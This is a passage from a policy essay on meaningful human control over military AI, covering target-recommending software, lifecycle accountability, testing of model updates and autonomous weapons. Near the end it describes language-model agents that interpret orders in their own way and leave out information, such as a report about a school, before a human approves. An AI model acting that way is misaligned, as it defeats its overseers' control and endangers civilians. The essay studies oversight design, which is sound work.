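- Training should teach sceptical use of the output as well as which buttons to press.

They would like these measures to be in a treaty, but they think the prospects for one are poor. Their second choice is national doctrine and military manuals.

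Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, is more pessimistic about software that proposes targets. She argues that once a system has turned raw data into a profile ready for attack, the officer has lost the context needed for a legal judgement, so approval is only "nominal input". She does not object to tools that only display information and leave people to identify the targets. Her account of lost context describes Brandt's desk well, but it seems too strong for Adler's, because Adler can open the folder behind a proposal and read the material the software used. Villar's argument supports keeping that folder accessible better than it supports rejecting every recommendation.

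### The NATO study

A research group in the NATO Science and Technology Organization reached similar conclusions from engineering and psychology in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. NATO released the report, dated December 2025, on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group treats control as the product of people, machines and organisations working together, so no single feature of the software can supply it. One person or several may exercise control, directly or indirectly, in real time or beforehand. Adler's refusal of the warehouse would be direct control in real time. A planner who stops the software from proposing anything near a hospital would be exercising control beforehand.

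The study identifies 17 possible methods. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, they range from design guidelines, through measures of how well operators understand the situation, to training for whole organisations. The group uses a "bow-tie" model to show how the methods affect one another. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) sets out this model in detail. The model places meaningful human control at the centre of a map and connects the small system of one person and one machine to the organisation around them, then to society and the global environment.

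A change at one level can strengthen or cancel a change at another. Suppose engineers give Brandt a screen that shows the age of every photograph. It will help him little if his headquarters still allows him only 20 seconds for a review, and even a longer review will help little if nobody has taught him what an old photograph implies. If a government also demands a public count of mistaken strikes, the headquarters has a reason to lengthen reviews and provide the training.

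Flemisch and colleagues distinguish effective control from meaningful control. In their example, a drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively, but control is meaningful only when it also serves social and ethical ends, as with a police officer and a well-trained police dog. By that standard, a targeting cell could strike exactly what it intends to strike and still lack meaningful control.

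The NATO group says there is no universal solution. The 17 methods are options to choose from, and it would be hard to tell from them whether a given headquarters had done enough. Participants at a separate symposium of the NATO Science and Technology Organization called for robust measures of meaningful human control, and worried that attention to human factors would again be "the first victim of speed".

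### What Adler and Brandt would need

None of these works specifies a number of minutes or a passing score, but an inspector could use their arguments to check five things at either desk.

The first is a minimum review time. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) makes enough time to understand the context and decide a condition of meaningful control. A minimum works only if it also limits the number of targets on the list. At ten minutes a target, one officer can review at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. A list of 400 would take nine shifts, so the headquarters must find more reviewers, wait or strike fewer targets. Time alone is not enough if the officer is tired, and Diggelen (2024) adds that people need sufficient mental resources and a system whose behaviour they can predict.

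The officer also needs independent evidence, meaning at least one piece of information that the software did not use. For the warehouse, this might be a new photograph or a call to an analyst who knows the district. A matching result from a second program doesn't count if that program uses the same outdated database, even if it reports high confidence.

The screen should show how uncertain the software is about each target. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, observes that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent chance that it isn't, although the two figures mean the same. The screen could show both figures, along with the number of errors to expect across the whole list. If the scores are accurate, about 20 of 400 such targets are not hostile. The scores don't cover who lives next door to a target, so the screen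 should also state what the software has not checked.

Next, the officer should record a written reason that goes beyond the score. An investigator can later test a reason such as "Fresh image shows launch tubes, no residents seen since Tuesday." The rule has to apply to approvals at least as much as refusals, because otherwise approving becomes the way to avoid paperwork, as Sterz and colleagues suspect. Officers may still paste in the same sentence every time, so someone has to read the entries.

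The last requirement is that the officer can refuse without any penalty to himself. No one should rate Brandt by how often he approves or punish him for a reasonable refusal that turns out badly. This requirement goes beyond causal power, but it removes a reason to approve. Silence should also count as refusal. Trabucco imagines a drone that requests permission, gets no answer from an operator who is still thinking, and fires with one second left, killing six non-combatants. Refusing can still do the campaign great harm, since the rockets in the warehouse may kill people tomorrow, and the officer should weigh that.

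### How much control is "meaningful"?

Critics have complained about the word "meaningful" almost from the start. Even *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), a briefing for the Geneva talks by two supporters of the concept, left open how far a person may be from an attack in distance or time. Trabucco objects that there is no agreed threshold for meaningful control. She also thinks that Article 36's information requirement repeats existing law, and that accountability comes too late to affect what a weapon does.

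The vagueness could cause trouble in a joint operation. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines two NATO allies that share a kill chain but have different national thresholds for allowing lethal action. NATO has made their machines compatible but has not settled whose threshold applies.

One reply is to make the standard depend explicitly on the situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the system performs its task, and the "then" part sets the kind of human control that the law would require. Such rules might require a full review for a planned strike in a town, but only a supervisor with a veto for missile defence at sea. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn tracking and tracing into four properties for developers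 to work towards. Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its threshold in machine-readable form before fielding a shared system.

These proposals show that people can make the term precise, but governments may still disagree on where to draw the line, and a better definition won't solve that political problem. "Appropriate" is no clearer, and the law of war requires commanders to avoid "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number.

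Trabucco's point about accountability is weaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing partly because people who know they will have to answer for a system have a reason to prevent its failures. Trabucco is right that the information requirement overlaps with existing law, but a legal duty to gather information is of little use to an officer whose working conditions make that impossible. The requirement also gives grounds for criticizing those conditions.

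### What slower approval costs

Trabucco also argues that having a person approve each attack gives up the main advantage of an autonomous weapon, its ability to act without waiting for human thought. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise calls it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them enough to meet requirements for human control, and proposes replacing control with command.

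The objection succeeds for weapons such as a ship's missile defence, where limits fixed in advance work better than approval.

The argument about speed is much less convincing for software that recommends targets, because governments already promise that a person will decide. AI saves time there mostly by searching and sorting. The software can still read in minutes the reports that General Votel's analysts never reached, and Adler can still take ten minutes to review the result. That delay matters very little if the target is a warehouse that has been on a list for months, but a rocket launcher that will drive away in five minutes may escape. A rule that allowed no exceptions would therefore be a bad one. Commanders would need a separate procedure for urgent targets, and an inspector would want to know how often they used it.

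### Officers who have no software

The complaint I find hardest to dismiss is that armed forces have never asked this much of officers who work without AI.

 

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls telling his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. No rule had required him to wait ten minutes or write down a reason. It seems odd to demand more of an officer whose software might catch such a mistake, and Ramos thinks a system that flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome. He wants machines to inform such decisions without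 making them.

Part of the answer is that the five requirements should depend on the time available, whether or not AI is involved. Nobody could have met them on that ridge, but a headquarters that plans a strike over several days can. An officer who approves a strike on a warehouse on the word of one tired analyst needs independent evidence, as does one who relies on AI.

Using software justifies some extra care, because a fault can kill many people before anyone notices a pattern. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a staff that produces 50 targets a year makes five mistakes a year, while one that produces 100 a day makes ten a day. The faster staff also finds many more real targets, so its higher number of mistakes doesn't prove that each of its strikes deserves a stricter test.

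The objection holds only if quick approvals with good software lead to fewer wrongful strikes than slow approvals without it. In that case, a rule that drove officers back to the slower method would result in more civilian deaths. Whether a longer review is worth the delay therefore depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewer catches.

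## The view that people need authority at every stage of a system's life

An officer can have ten minutes to decide, a recent photograph and a superior who tolerates refusals, and still be choosing from a list that other people shaped long before. Adler can reject the warehouse, but she can't change the software's training data, the score a building needs to appear on her screen or the districts where testers tried the software.

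On this view, people need authority at every stage of a system's lifecycle because control that begins with the approval comes too late. In *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark's AutoPractices Project, Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode warn that even senior leaders "may think they have more agency than they actually do" because of earlier decisions. Operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of a three-part series in *International Law Studies*.

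Supporters of this view think Brandt's approval is useful, since he may be the only person able to notice something that happened this morning. But rejecting a bad proposal only removes that one from the list, and the process that produced it will produce more.

### What each framework adds

The most detailed account of the earlier decisions is IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), by a research group at the engineering association's standards body. It divides a system's life into nine stages: the period before development, research, procurement, testing, training, political and strategic considerations, operational command, tactical use, and review, reuse or retirement. The stages can overlap or repeat. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, explain that five activities continue throughout, including risk assessment and the transfer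 of responsibility and knowledge. Testing is both a stage and one of these activities, so it continues after the system enters service.

Two 2025 papers in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* deal with putting principles into practice. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, by Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, argues that governments and others now have to spell out their principles on human agency in practical terms. Conn and Bode's *Establishing Human Responsibility and Accountability at Early Stages of the Lifecycle* concentrates on the beginning of a system's life.

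The AutoPractices Project builds on both papers. It defines agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to decide on suitable action in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. This definition applies to engineers and procurement officials as well as to Brandt. It does not include accountability, which real authority also requires.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, try to define control so that a buyer can test for it. Both work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and they draw on the NATO research group's work. They start from six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. For each dimension they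 give sample requirements with blanks in square brackets, and they leave the hard work of filling in the blanks to each project. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. A buyer could fill in "ten minutes per proposal", try the system with real officers, and send it back if the officers run out of time.

The AutoPractices toolkit is the most practical of these works. It arranges 54 groups of practices along IEEE's nine stages and identifies the people each stage mainly concerns. The project gathered the practices from 49 practitioners and researchers through surveys, interviews and workshops, so the toolkit records what experienced people believe will help but does not show that the practices reduce wrongful strikes.

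The *International Law Studies* series divides the subject among developers, commanders and operators rather than by stage of the system's life. Each group builds some judgement into the system or its use. The series is about autonomous weapons, but the division also suits software that only makes recommendations, and three groups are easier to remember than nine stages.

All of these frameworks are better at listing decisions than at assigning them. "Officials responsible for procurement" is a useful chapter heading, but an investigator can't tell from it who should explain why a faulty test was accepted. Somebody still has to assign each decision to one post.

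### Deciding what the tool is for

The first decision is whether to have the tool at all. A senior official who controls the money and can say no should make that decision. A programme manager would be a poor choice, because their job may depend on the tool being approved.

The AutoPractices Project wants officials to use this stage to settle the tool's purpose and its boundaries, which can be places, periods or types of target. Officials should also decide how much risk to accept, how much human intervention that risk calls for, and how long the system may run before someone retests it. Later staff can then measure the system against these choices. For example, a tester can find that one proposal in 20 is wrong, but can't say whether that is too many unless somebody with authority has set a limit.

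The official also needs to know how well people do the job without the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive, requires staff who replace or supplement an existing method with AI to consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. For Adler's headquarters, this would mean counting how often analysts working without the tool mistake a bakery for a rocket store, because most later arguments about the tool will make little sense without that number.

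Procurement can undo good decisions about a system's purpose. The AutoPractices Project warns that a supplier's priorities may overtake the buyer's objectives, especially if the armed force has become dependent on one company. If the contract lets the supplier install new versions automatically, nobody in the headquarters can refuse one, even those with formal authority over the system. Before signing, the buyer should secure access for independent testers and the right to refuse new versions.

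### Data, thresholds and the screen

During design, engineers choose the data that the software learns from. The AutoPractices Project asks them to record where the data came from, who selected and labelled it, and which regions it covers, because software trained mostly on images of one region may not work in another. The project also asks developers to make sure that people have read and understood the record.

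The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training the model, for testing it during development, and for a final check by a different team. Otherwise engineers may confirm only that the software recognises buildings from its training data. The ministry also requires an identified person to be responsible for matters such as the correctness of that data.

Lowering the score at which a building appears on the screen catches more rocket stores but also puts more bakeries on the list. Engineers can calculate how many of each to expect, but how many bakeries to risk for one more rocket store is a moral and political choice. The official who accepted the overall risk should therefore set the limit on that risk, and the head of the programme should choose a score that stays within it and record why. If the balance later proves wrong, they can restore the earlier setting.

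Designers also decide what Brandt will see. One participant in the AutoPractices Project wanted the screen to show "what constitutes the digital signature that creates a target", meaning the pieces of data that together led the software to propose it. The project also favours offering several courses of action and warns against nudging the officer towards one. Users and lawyers should help design the screen. Just Security's summary points out that if legal advisers join late, engineers will already have made some of the choices that determine whether the system can comply with the law of war.

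### Testing

The test director, who certifies the tool, should not answer to the supplier or the head of the programme, since both want it to pass. The director needs a set of buildings whose true use is known, drawn from the kind of district where the tool will be used and including some difficult cases, such as a school beside a barracks. Officers should take part in the tests, using the same screen and working at the same pace as they would in operations. The AutoPractices Project recommends testing how well people understand the system, as well as "whether the system works technically". It also advises governments not to rely only on results from suppliers or allies, and to keep the option of not deploying the system.

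Assaad and Dorsey believe that developers and armed forces have often sidelined testing in favour of speed. They also doubt that any dataset can capture a battlefield or that a simulation can reproduce one. Their doubts are a reason to make certificates narrow. A system that passes its tests in farmland should be certified only for farmland, and the test report should list the untested conditions.

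### Fielding and use

A commander then decides which headquarters get the tool, who is trained to use it and how many proposals each officer handles. Before deciding, the commander should see the test report and estimate the daily number of proposals, because a tool that passed when officers had ten minutes per building may not pass when they have 20 seconds.

Systems also tend to acquire new uses. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Project Maven, which became the Maven Smart System, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and started using it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a new function needs a new legal review. A sensible rule would let a local commander narrow the permitted uses immediately but require the test director and the senior official to agree before anyone widens them.

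At the desk, Adler decides whether to strike the warehouse. She needs the independent evidence described earlier, records her reason in writing, and can stop the strike by refusing. She should also be able to report patterns to the testers. If she rejects three bakeries in one morning, they need to know that day. The AutoPractices Project recommends logging the targeting process and collecting information during use, as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. In notes for a United Nations exchange, Bode (2026) adds that records should carry people's concerns along the chain of command.

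Records don't help much in organisations where nobody wants to hear bad news. The AutoPractices Project warns that without honest feedback, people may keep quiet about things that don't work, and that organisations that prize speed may overlook practices that protect human agency. Participants also raised feedback between users and developers in the project's earlier map of practices, from SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute involved in the project.

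### Keeping data current and retesting updates

Both the model's training data and the target database can go out of date. The model may have learned from images of an enemy that has since changed its habits. The database may still list a building under a use that ended years ago, as the target record at Minab did, and retraining the model does not correct that kind of error.

The head of target intelligence is a natural owner for the database. Each entry should show when somebody last checked it and how. The software could then block any proposal that relies on an expired entry, so Brandt doesn't have to notice the date. Correcting 1,000 addresses can change the list of targets as much as new code can. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to control changes to all data that influences an AI system's output as strictly as changes to the AI itself, and to record where data came from.

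People need to make a separate decision about each update to the model. Participants in the AutoPractices Project describe "tiny AI lifecycles" during use, in which staff collect new data and retrain the model on it. The UK ministry requires tests of both old and new abilities after an update, because a model can lose old abilities while learning new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an update that teaches the software to recognise a new launcher could make it worse at recognising schools.

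### Withdrawal

If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the UK directive requires staff to take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The AutoPractices Project suggests that a panel of military, legal, technical and other experts compare what happened in use with the original risk assessment. The options are to keep the system, update it, pause it, reuse parts of it or discontinue it. One person, probably the official who accepted the risk at the start, should make the decision with advice from the panel. The commander needs a separate power to pause the system immediately.

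Either power can become nominal. Suppose that after two years nobody at headquarters remembers how to build a target list by hand. The commander still has the authority to pause the software, but doing so would stop the campaign, so in practice the software will stay on. The AutoPractices Project recommends asking before development whether routine use might erode people's skills. A headquarters could also work without the tool for one day a month, which would maintain those skills and show what it would lose by withdrawing the tool.

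### One tool from purchase to retirement

Suppose a defence ministry buys software that proposes rocket stores as targets. This is one way to divide the decisions:

| Stage | Decision | Owner | Evidence | Record | Way to halt or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Buy the tool for use outside cities, with at most 5 wrong proposals in 100 | Senior defence official | Analysts' error rate without it | Purpose, boundaries and accepted error rate | Refuse or end funding |
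| Design | Set the score at which a building appears | Head of the programme | Wrong and missed buildings at each possible score | Chosen score, data sources and known gaps | Restore the earlier score |
| Testing | Certify version 1 for farmland and small towns | Independent test director | 4 wrong in 100 there, 12 in 100 in dense cities | Test report, including untested conditions | Withhold or suspend the certificate |
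| Fielding | Give it to two headquarters, with ten minutes per proposal | Commander | Certificate, training results, expected workload | Order setting places, dates and review time | Pause the tool or cut the workload |
| Use | Approve or reject the warehouse | Adler | New image, analyst's view, software's reasons | Written reason | Refuse the strike and report any pattern |
| Data upkeep | Accept or expire each building's entry | Head of target intelligence | Date and source of the last check | Log of changes | Block proposals based on expired entries |
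| Updating | Allow version 2 into use on day 40 | Independent test director | Both versions' results on the same buildings | Comparison and new certificate | Return to version 1 |
| Withdrawal | Retire the tool | Senior defence official | Log of errors, results of strikes, cost of working without it | Reasons, plus an archive of versions and data | Readmit it only with a new certificate |

The update on day 40 is the hardest case. The supplier has retrained the model on images from the first month of the operation and reports that version 2 makes about a third fewer mistakes. The test director runs both versions on 10,000 buildings, of which 200 really are rocket stores:

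| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket stores found | 144 | 180 |
| Rocket stores missed | 56 | 20 |
| Other buildings wrongly proposed | 6 | 20 |
| All mistakes | 62 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals in every 100 | 4 | 10 |
| Review time per proposal, with 25 hours of officers' time | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The supplier's report is accurate, because total mistakes have fallen from 62 to 40. But most of version 1's mistakes were rocket stores it missed, while half of version 2's are buildings it wrongly proposes for attack. The share of wrong proposals has risen from 4 in 100 to 10 in 100, twice the share the official accepted. Version 2 also makes more proposals, so each gets less review time unless the commander finds more reviewers.

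Brandt would probably not notice any of this. If he reviews 40 proposals, he can expect about four wrong ones instead of one or two, but his screen looks the same as it did yesterday. He can't count the errors unless someone tells him afterwards which proposals were wrong.

The test director can keep version 1. She can also ask the head of the programme to raise the score that version 2 requires, then test whether it still finds more rocket stores than version 1 once its wrong proposals are back below 5 in 100. She can't accept 10 in 100 herself, because only the senior official can change the limit. If the official changes it to get the extra 36 rocket stores, the decision will be recorded under the official's name.

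### If everyone has a share, who answers?

When several people have authority, each can blame the others, as has happened with other complex technology. When a software fault caused the first Ariane 5 rocket to fail in 1996, programmers, designers, testers and managers had all had a chance to expose the problem, and nobody held any one of them directly responsible. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, uses the term "authority confusion" for designs that blur who decides what. According to the summary in Just Security, "no single actor bears all responsibility". That is probably true of any large project, but Brandt's superiors could also use it as an excuse.

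The best reply is to give each decision one named owner. Many people may contribute to the test report, but only the test director signs the certificate, so an investigator who wants to know why version 2 went into use has one person to ask. Ulgen similarly wants a human always to be legally responsible throughout design, development and deployment. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) include in their definition of responsible AI that people can trace actions, and who is accountable for them, across the lifecycle.

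Handovers need the same treatment. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, requires the responsible officer on the receiving side to understand and accept the risk when an AI system moves from development into operational use. Officers change posts every few years, so a successor should also have to understand and accept the risk.

Each owner on the list needs the power to halt or reverse their decision. Without it, even a senior owner is in Brandt's position. Two decisions that each looked reasonable can also combine to cause a failure. For example, the test director may certify the tool on the assumption that officers get ten minutes, and the commander may later cut this to one because the enemy is advancing. The commander is responsible if the certificate states the ten minutes as a condition and lapses when someone breaks it, but otherwise the two can dispute who is responsible. Someone,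 probably the senior official, also has to be responsible for the system as a whole and look for such gaps.

Earlier owners don't relieve the last one. If Adler's photograph plainly shows a bakery, she can't defend the strike by pointing to the certificate.

The objection also assumes that responsibility is clearer when it all rests on the final approval. That is certainly simpler, but if only Brandt is accountable, the people who chose the score, skipped the test or installed the update don't have to explain what they did. With named owners, more people are accountable, each for something they could have changed.

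### When there is no time for every gate

The allocation also lets many people say no, and each person's decision takes time. If rockets are hitting a town every night, delaying a system for a week of testing may lead to more deaths than the faults the testing would uncover. Assaad and Dorsey reply that errors in military systems can kill, and that the commercial habit of fixing them with later updates may not transfer to war. This is a good reason not to release software carelessly, but it doesn't show that waiting is safer.

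Much of the delay is avoidable. Officials can settle the tool's purpose, the contract and the acceptable error rate in peacetime. Testers can keep a set of checked buildings ready, so that comparing two versions of the tool takes a night instead of a month. Boardman and McNeish list rapid testing of retrained systems among the measures for use during deployment, though they expect it to be hard to reassess human control quickly during an operation.

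For real emergencies, the owners can agree on a waiver in advance. The UK directive already lists a way of agreeing waivers as a typical planning objective. A good waiver would state who may grant it, which checks they may postpone, what extra limits apply in the meantime and when it expires.

Suppose the enemy switches to a smaller launcher that version 1 rarely recognises. The commander asks for version 2 tonight, and the senior official approves it for 72 hours. During that time the software may propose only isolated buildings, and two officers must review each proposal. The testers begin with a quick test of 50 proposals, which is worth doing but can't replace the longer test. If version 2 is really wrong 10 times in 100, there is about a one in nine chance that they will find two errors or fewer, which would look no worse than the old rate of 4 in 100. By the third day they have checked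 200 proposals, and the chance of finding eight errors or fewer is well below one in 100.

When the 72 hours end, the headquarters goes back to version 1 unless the test director has certified version 2. The return should be automatic, because otherwise someone has to declare the emergency over. A renewal should need approval from someone more senior than the official who signed the original waiver, or officials may keep renewing a three-day waiver for a year. Until the longer test is complete, nobody knows how often version 2 is wrong, and the main protection for civilians in the area is the rule against using it on buildings with neighbours.

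## The view that limits fixed in advance matter more than approval

The rule against proposing buildings with neighbours as targets is fixed in advance, so it protects the families next door even if Brandt is exhausted, has 20 seconds and forgets about them. Some writers think limits of this kind do more good than approval, and that with good enough limits a weapon can attack with nobody watching it. Others distrust last-minute approval just as much but don't trust armed forces to choose their own limits, so they want a treaty that bans some weapons and regulates the rest.

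### Control without supervision

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends off-the-loop weapons against the charge that nobody controls them. Wood thinks such a weapon can still be under meaningful human control, and the argument has five steps:

1. Control doesn't have to happen at the same time as the effect. A soldier who fires long-range artillery can't call the shell back, and few people think this makes the gun uncontrolled.
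2. Machines carry out processes and don't make decisions. What matters is how far people's choices determine what those processes can lead to.
3. People can rule out many results before launch by choosing the hardware, the time and place, and the description of the target.
4. If the person who launches the weapon understands it well enough to foresee the results that remain, the weapon extends that person's will.
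5. The risk of a mistake doesn't remove control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, though not everything that follows.

Wood concludes that a competent person who launches a well-limited weapon controls it and is responsible for using it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's terms to argue that people must be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules for an attack, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. Wood calls Article 36's demand for control over each attack a ban in disguise, because it would also rule out missile defences that few people object to.

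The first and last steps are hard to dispute. Wood also compares autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines. This comparison supports the argument less well, because most countries have banned anti-personnel mines for the harm they do after the soldiers who laid them have gone.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, to which Wood attaches conditions: the people involved must be competent and act in good faith, and the weapon must not go on learning in the field. Even then, control doesn't make a weapon acceptable. In Wood's view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. That control is a good reason to hold the shooter responsible, but it doesn't protect people nearby. Wood's argument shows that someone can be held responsible for an off-the-loop weapon, while civilians' safety from it depends on how good the limits are.

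Wood is more critical of decision-support systems, like the one at Brandt's desk, than of autonomous weapons like the drone. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits. With a decision-support system, the recommendation comes first and influences the officer's thinking. Wood argues that an officer who simply defers to it has surrendered their will, and compares such people to "meat-robots pressing buttons". Wood adds that good design and training can prevent this.

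The contrast is useful but a little too simple, because the difference lies more in how people work than in which machine they use. A commander can launch a drone on its default settings without much thought, and the belief that no farmers will be in the area may itself come from software. Adler reads the folder and phones an analyst before she decides.

### Limits on target, area, time and number

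Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can set four kinds of limit:

- Target: the weapon attacks only if every sensor indicates a tank, and never attacks anything with certain markings. The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further and restrict autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a warehouse would not, because it becomes a target only through what people keep in it.
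- Area: the weapon searches a zone with no farms or building sites. Its fuel can enforce part of this limit, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't reach a city 50 miles away.
- Duration: the weapon searches at night, when farmers are indoors, and switches itself off after a set time. A short search also leaves less time for the situation to change.
- Number of attacks: the weapon carries a single warhead, so it can't repeat a mistake.

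Suppose the weapon mistakes one bulldozer in ten for a tank. Two bulldozers an hour pass through the zone by day, and one every ten hours at night. If the weapon searches for eight hours in daylight and has enough warheads, it will encounter 16 bulldozers and attack 1.6 of them on average. If the commander allows only two hours at night, it will encounter 0.2 and attack 0.02, or one bulldozer in every 50 missions. The weapon is no better at recognising tanks, but mistakes are 80 times rarer per mission. A force that launches 500 of these weapons under the night limit should still expect to hit ten bulldozers, so someone also has to limit the number of launches.

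The calculation depends on accurate traffic figures. If a road crew has started working at night, the time limit will protect nobody, and no one will be watching to notice the crew. Tight limits also let some tanks escape, so a losing commander has a reason to loosen them. This is much easier when the limit is a setting than when it depends on the size of the fuel tank.

The same kinds of limits, such as the rule that keeps the rocket-store tool out of cities, also suit software that only makes recommendations. A headquarters could also make each proposal expire after a day. These limits would help Brandt more than another reminder to be careful.

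### Settling the balance of errors in advance

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that control in high-stakes settings lies mainly in a system's design. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The colour means little, so they look at how the van is moving, what time it is, and whether the van is near a known threat.

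Santoro reasons that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on an intuition that stress and tiredness may distort. Some people object that every battle is too new for a model to handle, and Santoro similarly replies that a single person in a hurry is unlikely to do better.

Someone has to weigh the risk of missing a bomb against the risk of killing a family, whoever judges the van. Santoro wants institutions to decide this beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't depend on how nervous each operator is. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a pattern of attacks its designers didn't expect, and step in then rather than override individual decisions.

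He is right that the balance is a policy choice, like the score for the rocket-store tool. But a soldier may know something that the model doesn't, such as that the van's driver is the local baker. That knowledge helps even if the soldier is no better than the model at judging vans in general. Santoro's objection concerns operators under extreme time pressure who have "no more information than the system itself possesses", which describes Brandt but not Adler. When a situation is new, a person with time can also notice that something is odd and wait.

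A monitor watching for patterns cannot see one until several attacks have happened, and by then the first few families have died. Monitoring is therefore much more useful when the system has to stop for a check after a fixed number of attacks.

### Software that interprets its own orders

Limits fixed in advance are useful only if the system applies them as people expected. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, doubts that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will do this. Such an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as databases or drones, checks the results and tries again. Davidovic is mainly concerned about agents that combine reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield.

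In one of her examples, a commander says in plain language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which. Four features make an agent good at this task:

- Initiative: it can send another drone to look, and work out for itself when to consult a person.
- Interpretation: it can make sense of a vague patrol report and of the commander's own words.
- Pursuit of goals: it can divide the search into smaller tasks and reorder them when something changes.
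- Memory: if shade from trees altered a vehicle's colour last time, it can accept a lower level of confidence this time.

Older systems needed people to specify most of this in advance. With an agent, the same order can lead to different behaviour on two days that look identical to the commander, because the agent's stored memory differs. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must be part of an ordinary explanation of why something happened. She argues that neither the engineers' intentions nor the commander's would adequately explain why a strike hit one truck and not another.

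Davidovic doesn't think a final human approval is enough. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges in good faith. To find out why an innocent person faced trial, people would look at what the officer left out, and she thinks an AI agent is in the officer's position. She also argues that people can't supervise an agent in real time without another AI system to interpret its work for them.

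Davidovic reasons from how agents work and doesn't measure how far they depart from their instructions. She also says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform she uses as an example, has a language model at its centre. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the problem is unlikely to stay hypothetical.

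Her objection doesn't refute Wood, who already excludes weapons that learn in the field. An agent with a memory arguably belongs in that category, since its behaviour changes with experience even if nobody retrains the model. But her objection does show that physical limits, such as how much fuel a weapon carries, are more trustworthy than instructions a language model has to interpret, such as "stay away from farms". Davidovic recommends guardrails and parts of the control software that no language model interprets. For instance, ordinary code could reject any coordinates outside the permitted zone.

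Agents that assemble information are harder to limit in this way, because a boundary on a map doesn't stop an agent from leaving out the report about the school.

Davidovic rejects a ban on these uses as unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already adopting agents. She prefers new testing methods, stronger technical oversight and a limit on how far human judgement may be from the result. She also wants policymakers to stop relying on human judgement where it can't have any effect. Existing use is a weak reason to rule out a ban, though, since many states banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions when armies held millions of them.

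### Bans for some weapons and rules for the rest

Wood assumes good faith because no rule would matter to people who intend to ignore them all. Most armed forces probably fall somewhere in between and will keep a limit until it becomes a serious burden, which is the best reason for putting limits into law.

The Red Cross proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of their use, restrict where commanders may use them, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off. Wood recommends many of the same limits, but a treaty would prevent commanders from dropping them when they became inconvenient.

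The ban on targeting people rests partly on an ethical objection to letting a machine's process end a life. There is also a practical reason, which is that sensors may not recognise when a fighter is wounded or trying to surrender and is therefore legally protected. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. At informal talks in early 2026, one delegation proposed banning any system that does not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. That wording would bring back the argument about what "meaningful" means, whereas a ban on attacking people is fairly easy to understand.

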